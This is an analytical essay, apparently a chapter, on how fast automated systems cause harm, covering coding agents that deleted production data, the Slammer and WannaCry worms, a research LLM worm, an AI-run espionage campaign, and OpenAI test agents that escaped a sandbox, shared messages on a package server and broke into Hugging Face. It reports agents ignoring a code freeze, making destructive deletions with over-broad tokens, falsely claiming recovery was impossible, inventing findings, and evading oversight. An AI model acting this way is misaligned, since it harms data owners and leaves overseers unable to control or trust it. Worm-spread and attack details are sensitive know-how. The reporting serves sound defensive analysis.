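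### Agents that erased company data

Coding agents have brought runaway software to much smaller firms. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which wrote the code from his plain-language descriptions. Nine days in, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

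Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. By SaaStr's own account, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. Replit apps then also used one database for both testing and live data, so an agent working on the app could reach the real records.

When asked about it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", as quoted by Fortune (2025). It also told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked, as he reported in posts that LatestLY reproduced. The agent explained the deletion by saying that it had panicked at empty search results. That explanation deserves no more trust than its claim about recovery, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what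 happened inside the model.

Replit responded by giving each app separate databases for development and live use. According to its current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database. Replit's *Data recovery* instructions explain how customers can restore the live database to an earlier point. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing, though SaaStr doubted that this would be a true freeze.

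A deletion on Friday 24 April 2026 was faster and did more damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its coding tool, Cursor, was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test version of the system. The agent hit a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an access token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it allowed every action on the account.

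The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the live database. Jer Crane, founder of the firm that lost the data, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this took nine seconds. The ordinary backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the data was already gone. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. He restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails.

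After Crane published his post, Railway recovered all the data, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side. Railway keeps a separate set of backups elsewhere in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Although each man could blame the other's company, they agree that a single request from the agent deleted the volume at once, with a token that was far too powerful. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers, but Abdelwahab wrote that narrower ones existed and that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

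Neither deletion was permanent, but others may have been. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent that had access to a production server. The show reportedly could not air.

### Harm that accumulates and harm done in one step

Nine seconds of Knight's trading cost about $1.5 million on average, a sum it could have absorbed. Its losses grew with each trade, so every second taken off the response time would have saved money. The harm formula describes this kind of case, a steady flow of small actions. At PocketOS, a single action did nearly all the harm, and the firm lost its database seconds after Railway's system received the request. A kill switch that worked in one second instead of ten minutes would have saved no data unless somebody had pressed it before the request went out.

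For harm done in one step, the response time drops out of the sum:

expected harm = chance that the agent takes the step × value of what it destroys × share that nobody can restore

People can reduce each of these terms only in advance. A token that can change web addresses but not delete volumes brings the chance close to zero. Separate databases reduce what an agent can reach, and a backup stored elsewhere reduces the share lost for good. Written instructions also lower the chance, but Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents instructions, and the agents broke them. Crane concluded that instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the systems that receive an agent's requests.

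Speed matters less in these cases than it seems to, because a person with the same token could have sent the same request, and Railway would have deleted the volume just as fast. The danger is not new either. Lemkin recalled that the first rule his chief technology officer ever taught him was never to touch the production database. But agents may be more likely than people to send such a request. Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift, and often doesn't know that a business depends on the volume. This is plausible, but he offers no figures on how often people make the same mistake.

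Running many copies at once matters more, because it makes rare mistakes common. Suppose, hypothetically, that one agent session in 100,000 ends with a disastrous deletion. A developer who runs one session a day would wait about 270 years for it, while a service that runs 100,000 sessions a day would see about one every day. Each deletion would hit a different customer, so the losses, though serious for each one, would stay separate, as they did in the tiny stock crashes that traders learned to ignore.

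In September 2026 a developer alleged on Reddit that the coding agent Claude Code had erased 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The claim rests on one person's word, and the post has since disappeared. The agent had been rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows shortcuts to folders elsewhere. It treated these as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent deleted about 470 files a second, so stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved more than two thirds of the files, but 30 seconds is barely enough time to notice that something is wrong. The deletion also ruined the project's version history, and the developer had no copy elsewhere.

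Designers can also make a one-step harm slow enough for people to stop. When someone deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing anything, and the owner could cancel. Requests from programs, including the agent's, skipped the wait because Railway had built that route for automated scripts. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes, so an owner now has two days to notice a missing database, compared with the nine seconds Crane reported. A brake set in advance would have worked for PocketOS, as it would have for Knight, so by that test both suffered ordinary engineering failures.

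Delays and backups work for deletions because the data can stay where it is until the delay ends. They don't help once an agent has sent a password to a stranger. To protect against that, a firm would have to hold outgoing messages for a while and lose some of the speed it bought the agent for.

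## Slammer and WannaCry, worms that spread faster than people could respond

Knight Capital's staff could have ended their losses by disconnecting one router, but nobody can stop a worm that way because its copies run on computers that belong to thousands of organisations. Slammer and WannaCry were two such worms, and neither contained any AI. In January 2003, Slammer reached more than 90% of the computers it could infect within ten minutes. In May 2017, WannaCry locked files in hospitals and companies around the world until a researcher unknowingly halted the damage.

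### Why a worm doubles

A worm relies on a flaw in some widely used program that lets a stranger's message take control of a computer. In the simplest design, random scanning, an infected machine sends the malicious message to addresses it picks at random. Most attempts reach nothing useful. When one reaches a computer with the flaw, that computer starts sending too. Two machines find victims twice as fast as one, so the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. It slows once most of the vulnerable machines already have the worm:

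new infections per second = *K* × infected machines × share of vulnerable machines still uninfected

*K* is the number of victims that one infected machine finds per second at the start of the outbreak, and the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by *K*.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives the figures needed to estimate how fast Slammer spread. At least 75,000 computers had the flaw it used, out of about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, so roughly one attempt in 57,000 found a victim. In the early phase, an infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second. It therefore found a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the infected population should have doubled about every 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, measured from recorded traffic.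 The two figures would match if about 88,000 machines had been vulnerable, which is quite possible, since 75,000 counts only those the researchers saw.

### Ten minutes in January 2003

Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. At 8.5 seconds each, that is about 2.3 minutes if nothing slows the worm down. Exponential growth also makes a worm hard to notice until it has nearly finished spreading. On these figures, one minute after the start only about 130 machines worldwide would have had Slammer, fewer than one in 500 of those it could infect. The rest would be infected in the next 80 seconds.

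The real worm took longer because its copies competed with each other for network capacity. The whole program fit in a single packet of 404 bytes, smaller than a short email, and an infected machine could send one packet after another without waiting for replies. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, so it doubled only every 37 minutes and would have needed ten hours for the same 16 doublings. Slammer was limited mainly by the capacity of its victims' internet connections, which its copies soon filled. After about three minutes the attempts peaked at some 55 million a second across the internet, only as many as 14,000 machines would have sent at the early rate. Some networks collapsed under the load, which slowed the worm further.

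People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's packets, which were easy to recognise and arrived at a port (a numbered entry point on a computer) that carried little other important traffic. The filters cleared the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that there was "no conceivable way for system administrators to respond to threats of this speed" and that defences against worms had to be automatic. They also noted that the operators were lucky that Slammer used this port. If it had used the port that carries web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

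Most of Slammer's harm came from network congestion. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals. The worm's unknown author chose to have it run only in a computer's memory, so restarting and patching a machine got rid of it. Nicholas Weaver, a member of the research team, said in an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of every infected machine. Operators who responded an hour later would have been too late to save the data.

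In July 2002 a researcher found the flaw that Slammer later exploited, and Microsoft released a patch, a correction to the program, before the flaw became public. Owners of the affected computers thus had months to act before the outbreak but only a few minutes once it began.

They also had a warning about speed. In August 2002, *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, used data from Code Red to argue that a better worm could take over as many as ten million computers. Such a worm could start with a hit list of vulnerable addresses that the attacker had collected in advance. Exponential growth is slow at the start, and a list of 10,000 machines would have skipped 13 of Slammer's 16 doublings. The copies could also divide the remaining addresses among themselves, so that they didn't keep trying the same ones. With a complete hit list, the simulated worm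 reached nearly all its targets in under thirty seconds, according to lecture slides by Suskin, also called *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*. Slammer used neither method. Staniford and colleagues also called for a counterpart to the Center for Disease Control, with a view of the whole internet, to deal with worms. A stock exchange can see its whole market and pause it, but on the internet in 2003 every owner had to install the patch separately.

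### The web address that halted WannaCry

WannaCry began to spread at about 9 a.m. British time on Friday 12 May 2017. It was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Ransomware often arrives in an email that somebody has to open, but WannaCry could infect a computer without any action by its user. It used an attack method leaked from the US National Security Agency to exploit a flaw in the system that Windows computers use to share files, and each infected machine then searched for others to infect.

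Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, was on holiday that week. According to his account in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), he looked at other researchers' reports at 10 a.m., saw nothing unusual and went out to lunch. When he came back at about 2:30 p.m., hospitals across the country were reporting infections. He ran a copy of the program on a test machine, noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered it. He did this routinely, because his job included taking over addresses that malicious programs contact, to count and warn the victims. He had registered several thousand in the previous year.

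Hutchins had stopped WannaCry's spread by registering a web address, but he did not know it. Another researcher asked him for the sample and could not get it to run, which puzzled them both. After 6:23 p.m., more than nine hours into the outbreak, a colleague examined the code and told Hutchins that registering the address had set off the encryption. Darien Huss, an engineer at the security company Proofpoint, had just published the opposite conclusion. Hutchins tested the program and found that it did nothing when it could reach the address, but encrypted his test files when he blocked the connection. He jumped around the room with joy.

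The program first tried to connect to the address. It went ahead if the connection failed and shut down if it succeeded. Hutchins thought this was more likely a clumsy way to avoid study than a kill switch the attackers had built in for themselves, as some people believed. Researchers examine suspicious programs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Some sandboxes answer every request, even one to an address that does not exist, so an answer from an unregistered address would be a sign that the program was in a sandbox. Once Hutchins had registered the address, every copy in the world got an answer and shut down.

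Every copy contained the same check, so one registration disabled them all. Shared code usually makes correlated failures more damaging, but here it helped stop the attack. Hutchins warned the next day that someone could remove the check and start again. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version with a different address, which the company's researchers had also registered. Registering the addresses did not restore files that the program had already encrypted.

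Microsoft had released a patch for this flaw too, months before the outbreak, but some people still hadn't installed it afterward. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that NotPetya, a worm that used the same flaw later in 2017, caused more than $10 billion of damage.

### Hutchins's objection

In September 2026 Hutchins returned to the subject in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026). He rejects security companies' claims that AI has let attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can keep up. The sales pitch is older than today's agents. In a post about WannaCry, Tsonchev, of the security company Darktrace, wrote that "infections traveling at machine speed require an equivalent response time", which he thought only machine learning could provide.

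By Hutchins's account, a worm that Cornell University student Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988 infected 10% of the internet in under 24 hours. Slammer and WannaCry came later, as did Emotet, a network of 1.6 million hijacked computers that spread through its victims' email and in later versions replied to their unanswered messages. Hutchins estimates that an empty server on the internet today receives hundreds of thousands of automated attacks a day. Some still come from WannaCry. He now says that registering the address stopped the ransomware but not the worm, which went on to reach between 3 and 16 million computers.

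Next to these programs, he argues, a language model is one of the slowest forms of automation. In the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello", WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems. He is right about the speed of a single step, so agents are not uniquely fast. But that speed matters less to whether people can stop them. WannaCry's first victims had been infected for more than five hours when Hutchins began looking at it, and an agent that needs several seconds for each step can take thousands of steps in that time.

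Hutchins makes a similar point about ordinary break-ins. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the interval between an attacker's first foothold in a network and the move to another machine or a more powerful account. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Hutchins stresses that the average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A company's response, from the first alert through several rounds of review to the repair, can take days. If the repair alone takes 30 minutes, the average attacker breaks out before it is finished, even when an AI system reads the alert within a millisecond. In the terms used for nuclear plant operators, such a system shortens detection and perhaps understanding, but not decision or execution.

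Hutchins wants companies to prevent attacks, or to stop them by fixed rules. Windows can keep passwords in a sealed part of the computer that an intruder cannot read, which works however fast the attack moves. Network managers can block connections between machines that have no reason to talk to each other. For alerts that are rarely false, such as an attempt to copy stored passwords, he would have software cut the machine off at once and let people investigate afterwards. A company can always reconnect a computer, he writes, "but you can't un-ransom a network". Knight's technicians had no rule of this kind. Neither these measures nor the automatic defences that Moore and colleagues called for require AI.

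The weak point of prevention is that people have to carry it out. Casey Ellis, a security entrepreneur, sums up the difficulty in the title of a post, *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026). Companies must approve changes, find the budget and keep old equipment running. He gives the example of an airport computer that still uses Windows XP because other software depends on it. The history of worms supports his point. Patches existed for Slammer and WannaCry, and by the time of NotPetya the world had seen what happened to those who had not installed them. The patches show that these worms could have been contained, but patches make the next outbreak less likely only if owners install them.

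Hutchins's other main claim, that attackers have barely adopted AI, is harder to check because outsiders can't inspect his evidence, which comes from more than ten years of access to criminals' own systems. The blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* (flyingpenguin) agrees with his advice but criticizes him for accepting CrowdStrike's 29 minutes while giving no weight to the same report's 89% rise in attacks by groups that use AI. The criticism has some merit, although the number of such attacks would still be small if it started small.

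Hutchins also cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that many experts then considered the best at hacking, took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, although the network had no active defences. He puts the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough to hire people instead. But the institute also found that the model got further the more it could spend on computing, with no sign of levelling off. flyingpenguin objects that Hutchins priced a model that criminals could not buy, when much cheaper ones were openly available.

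### If one way in fails, an agent can try another

The best reply to Hutchins is that AI agents can adapt, even if he is mostly right about speed. Slammer had one way into a computer, so one patch closed it, and WannaCry had one check in its code, so one web address stopped it. An agent that finds one flaw patched can look for another that isn't. In *You can't patch your way out of it*, Page (2026) reports this argument from security experts, along with the views of others who are less alarmed.

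The reply slightly oversimplifies older worms. Nimda, in 2001, used at least five methods of infection (Dyck 2002, *Geekspeak*), and WannaCry was back with a new address within three days. But Nimda could not add to its methods, and a person had to write each new version of WannaCry, which gave defenders time to respond. The question is whether an agent can make such changes itself, during the attack, on machines it has never encountered before.

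Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, built a worm that contained a freely available language model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics chip. They ran the worm inside a sealed network of 33 virtual machines, a mix of Windows servers, Linux servers and small connected devices, each given at least one known weakness. On each target, the worm looked for a weakness, wrote an attack, and tried something else if the attack failed. If it succeeded, it installed a copy of itself, which then attacked other machines.

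In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. It used different attacks on different machines. Some of the weaknesses were badly chosen passwords or careless settings, which no patch can fix, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. When one copy found a password, all the others could use it. The worm could also use flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. Given the published descriptions of such flaws, it took full control of three affected machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

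The worm had no single off switch either. Copies on weak machines sent their requests to copies on machines with powerful chips, and if one of those went down, the requests went to another. Hutchins's calculations of what an attack costs don't apply to the worm, because it ran on its victims' hardware. Several times it changed its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers put every safeguard outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it. A check inside the program, like the one that halted WannaCry, would be unreliable here.

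For now, the same experiment is also the best evidence against the reply. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly one machine every seven hours. The number of infected machines grew in a straight line at first, rather than doubling as Slammer's did, and then levelled off. Guan and colleagues attribute the pace to the hundreds of language model calls each target required. Their test may even overstate the worm's speed, since a shared pool of chips answered those calls in most of the experiments. An operator who took an hour to block it, as many did with Slammer, would have acted in time.

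Only 44% of the attempts to break in worked, mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. Failed attempts leave traces, and one expert in The New York Times' *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) said such agents "do weird stuff" that can trigger defences, though he expected them to improve. The test network had no antivirus software or active firewall to trigger, every machine had a weakness, and every machine could reach every other. But the researchers had also deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, and they expect better models and faster chips to shorten the five days.

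An attacker that can adapt also weakens some defences more than others. A patch closes one hole, so it helps much less against an attacker that can look for others. A rule that stops an office printer from contacting the payroll server doesn't depend on which hole the attacker has found. Hutchins recommends this kind of separation, as do Guan and colleagues, whose own network lacked it. Patching still helps, because even an adaptable agent needs an open hole. Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, tells people to install their updates because "every door you close is one less way in", as the University of Toronto quotes him.

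There is less evidence that agents adapt in real attacks than in the laboratory. The most telling example in the reply to Hutchins is an amateur in Addis Ababa who used ordinary commercial coding agents to break into at least fourteen companies, according to session logs published in June 2026. He gave the agents short commands and told them that the work was an authorised security test. They supplied skill that he did not have, on networks that differed from one another. But he chose the targets himself and nothing copied itself, so his time still limited the attacks. State-backed attackers had already tried the same approach on a larger scale in September 2025, with a few people directing agents against about thirty organisations.

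## The AI-run espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group. China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking. The group had directed Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the attack as "largely executed without human intervention", but people made the important decisions.

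An operator entered a target, and ordinary software written by the group (Anthropic calls it a framework) divided the work among many instances of Claude. Using mostly free security-testing tools, these instances surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. They worked on several targets at once and kept written records, so an operator could resume an intrusion days later or hand it to a colleague.

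Anthropic estimates from the timing and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the work. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's announcement originally said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day. The corrected pace is still far beyond a human hacker's, but it does not require any instance to be especially fast. If each request took ten seconds to process, three requests a second would keep about 30 instances busy, and most of the speed would come from running many instances at once.

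### Approval at a few points

The attackers kept people in charge of the steps that mattered most to them. An operator had to approve Claude's move from surveying a network to attacking it, its use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions per intrusion. Even if all 30 intrusions had run to completion, the operators would have made no more than about 180 of these decisions.

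Anthropic gives two examples of how much time Claude and the human operator each spent. Finding a weakness and using it to break in took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. If Claude works for three hours and then waits ten minutes for an answer, the wait makes the job less than 6% longer. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, where a person had to approve every step, waiting cut the agents' speed to a quarter. Human approval slows agents much less when they need it only a few times. A company could control its own agents this way, provided it knows in advance which steps are dangerous.

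Human approval did not protect the victims, because GTG-1002's operators were checking that the theft was worth continuing. But it did tie the campaign to human working hours. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. If Claude finished a stage at seven in the evening, the next approval might not come for fourteen hours.

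### Labour per target

Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a similar figure on 17 December 2025. In his written statement, part of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he compared Claude's share to the work of a ten-person team under one operator. This fits the estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work, because a person who does a tenth of the work on each intrusion can run ten times as many. But all of these figures come from the same company's reading of the same logs, so they don't independently confirm each other.

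The estimate also leaves out the framework, which people had to build and which Klein called the hardest part. The labour per target is therefore:

hours of human work per target = hours to build the framework ÷ number of targets + hours of decisions and checking per target

Suppose the framework took 1,000 hours to build and each target needs one hour of an operator's time. An attack on 30 targets then takes about 34 hours of human work per target, and an attack on 1,000 takes two hours per target. An attacker who already has the framework therefore has a reason to add targets that were not previously worth a skilled hacker's time. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told the same hearing that small businesses, hospitals and schools would increasingly face full-scale attacks for this reason.

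### Invented passwords

Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so operators had to check every result. Graham told Congress that the extra time this took limited the group's effectiveness.

Anthropic has not said how long this checking took. If it raised the operators' share of the work from 10% to 20%, each of them could do the work of only five people instead of ten, however fast Claude ran. The attackers could get past this limit only by using a model that made fewer mistakes or by letting mistakes through. Letting them through is risky for spies because a false password can set off an alarm at a target they particularly want. A criminal with thousands of interchangeable targets can move on to the next one.

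### Who stopped it

One of Anthropic's automatic detection systems flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and a person began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days, staff worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them and notified victims. More than three weeks may have passed between the first attack and the last ban. Each victim had much less time to respond, because Claude needed only two to six hours to empty a database.

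Anthropic could stop the instances because they all ran through its service, much as the Chicago exchange could pause all trading in the E-mini. But closing the accounts could not recover stolen data. Evidence suggested that the group had already given other teams access to some networks, so victims still had to find and remove the intruders.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", according to CyberScoop. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which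 tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. Graham said again in December that the company was sharing them with partners, including other AI developers. These partners can therefore check some parts of the account that the public cannot.

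Anthropic's full report partly answers Easterly's questions. It gives the approval points, sample timings and kinds of error, but no logs and no count of failures. The estimate of 80–90% is the hardest figure to assess because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, which it used to recommend AI for defence. But a company inventing a frightening product would be unlikely to stress that the product made up passwords. The broad outline is credible, and the percentages are best read as one company's estimates.

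Beaumont is right that the methods were ordinary, and Anthropic agrees. The campaign could still have been serious, because old methods become more dangerous when one person can use them against many more targets.

### Minutes to attack, weeks to repair

Most of the companies that measure how fast intruders move also sell protection against them. CrowdStrike (2026), the vendor whose 29-minute average breakout time Hutchins cited, says this was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

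Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measured how long intruders take to hand their access to a second group, often one that locks files for ransom. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The delay shrank because the first group now often installs the second group's tools while breaking in, which does not require AI. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, writes that the firm does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. By September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws.

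Victims take much longer to notice. In Mandiant's cases, the median time before anyone discovered an intruder was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days, because spies gain by staying hidden and have little need to hurry. GTG-1002's campaign came to light sooner than that, partly because the attackers sent their work through a company that was looking for misuse.

How quickly attackers exploit newly published flaws is harder to establish. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity agents and EU law, uses the European Union's vulnerability database to show that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from about 550 days for flaws published in 2019–2021 to between 3 and 11 days, depending on severity, for those published in 2024–2026. The data end on 1 July 2026 and so omit any later exploitation of recent flaws, which would lower the median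 even if attackers had not become faster. This probably explains only part of the fall, since flaws from 2024 had been public for at least 18 months by then.

The dates are also unreliable. Luxembourg's national computer incident centre examined records of 3,758 exploited flaws and found a patch date for only 15.7% of them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, also found that about two thirds of the exploitation dates were only the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw. In 40% of cases, an early version of their data recorded the publication of attack code as an attack. The widely quoted Zero Day Clock, which gives a mean of about three hours for 2026, also counts the first public attack code, so it does not measure when attacks begin.

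Among the flaws for which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could tell which came first, the patch preceded exploitation for 307 and followed it for 59, by a median of 7.6 days. But Mandiant estimates that in 2025 exploitation came on average seven days before the patch. The two results may not conflict, because the mean can be far from the typical case if attackers used a few flaws in secret for a long time.

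Defenders take weeks to fix flaws even when a patch exists. The telecoms company Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, and fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. CISA officials cited these figures when they tightened patching deadlines for federal agencies, CyberScoop reports. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in break-ins through unpatched flaws more to slow patching than to AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse.

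The new rules, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, give agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and let them postpone many others. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. In some cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. But to choose the urgent 1%, an agency has to know which flaws attackers will use. *Certifying Ghosts* found that, of the flaws exploited within a day, 42% had been given less than a 10% chance of exploitation by a standard forecast.

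Agents may also shorten the time defenders have to prepare a patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. Open-source projects usually prepare a fix in private before they announce a flaw, but a rumour could now be enough for attackers to find the flaw before the fix is released.

### A campaign without individual approval

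On 31 August 2026 one operator used a few hundred agents to attack PaperCut, software that schools and offices use to manage printers. The security vendor GreyNoise found that the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours. Once the full campaign began, the attacker broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each break-in. SC Media reports GreyNoise's total as at least 440 servers and 395 named organisations.

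Sending out a finished attack is ordinary automation, and the Slammer worm did it far faster. The agents saved time in the preparation, by writing the attack code and assembling the list. They were less successful afterwards, gaining full control of the network at only 12 victims, although at one American high school this took seven minutes. The operator tried to exclude organisations in 28 countries, but the agents attacked some of them anyway.

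Ezra and Zhang (2026) write in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the flaws were disclosed four days before the attack. If a patch was available at disclosure, an organisation that installed it within three days would have escaped, but one that took 43 days, the median Verizon reported, would not. Patching quickly does not always help. Some weeks later, attackers tried to exploit two flaws in PHP, a language that runs most websites, on Amazon's decoy servers twelve hours before a fix existed.

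*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google researchers also discovered an agent framework that exploited patched flaws with no human input. GTG-1002 therefore chose to have people approve steps in its attacks, and other attackers need not do so. The PaperCut operator also used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so there may have been no AI company that could close the account.

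## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sandbox when agents escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, whereas the operators of GTG-1002 had chosen their victims and approved each stage of an attack. OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week after Hugging Face shut them out.

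OpenAI described the incident in a technical report on 26 August, a month after Hugging Face published a detailed timeline. Also on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

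### Three warnings before the break-in

The tests used a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that keep its public models from hacking, to measure the most a model could do. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that fetched packages from outside.

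Agents had been misusing this package server since the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file that its task required, so it left a note on the server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server became a message board. By 26 May some agents were also reaching the internet through it. An internal team noticed both problems around then, but the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the message board or what it meant.

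On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The agents had gained administrator rights over the server the evening before. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the server down. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover on it. They took the server offline, closed the route to administrator rights and built a replacement, which erased the agents' messages. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

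People had plenty of time before this point. The June alert came 14 days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and the July outage came a week before. Stopping the tests either time would probably have prevented the break-in. The problem was detected both times, but people failed to understand it and make the right decision.

The July repair also left part of the problem in place, because erasing the messages could not remove a habit that one model had already learned. That model, which later did most of the damage, had trained while agents were using the first message board. OpenAI afterwards reviewed one of the training runs behind it and found that agents shared data without permission much more often as training went on.

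### The break-in, 8 to 13 July

At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), within hours of the restart, agents reached the internet again by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server. By that evening they had also built a new message board on the server.

The agents then looked for anything that might help with their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host relevant material. On 9 July they took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the other agents.

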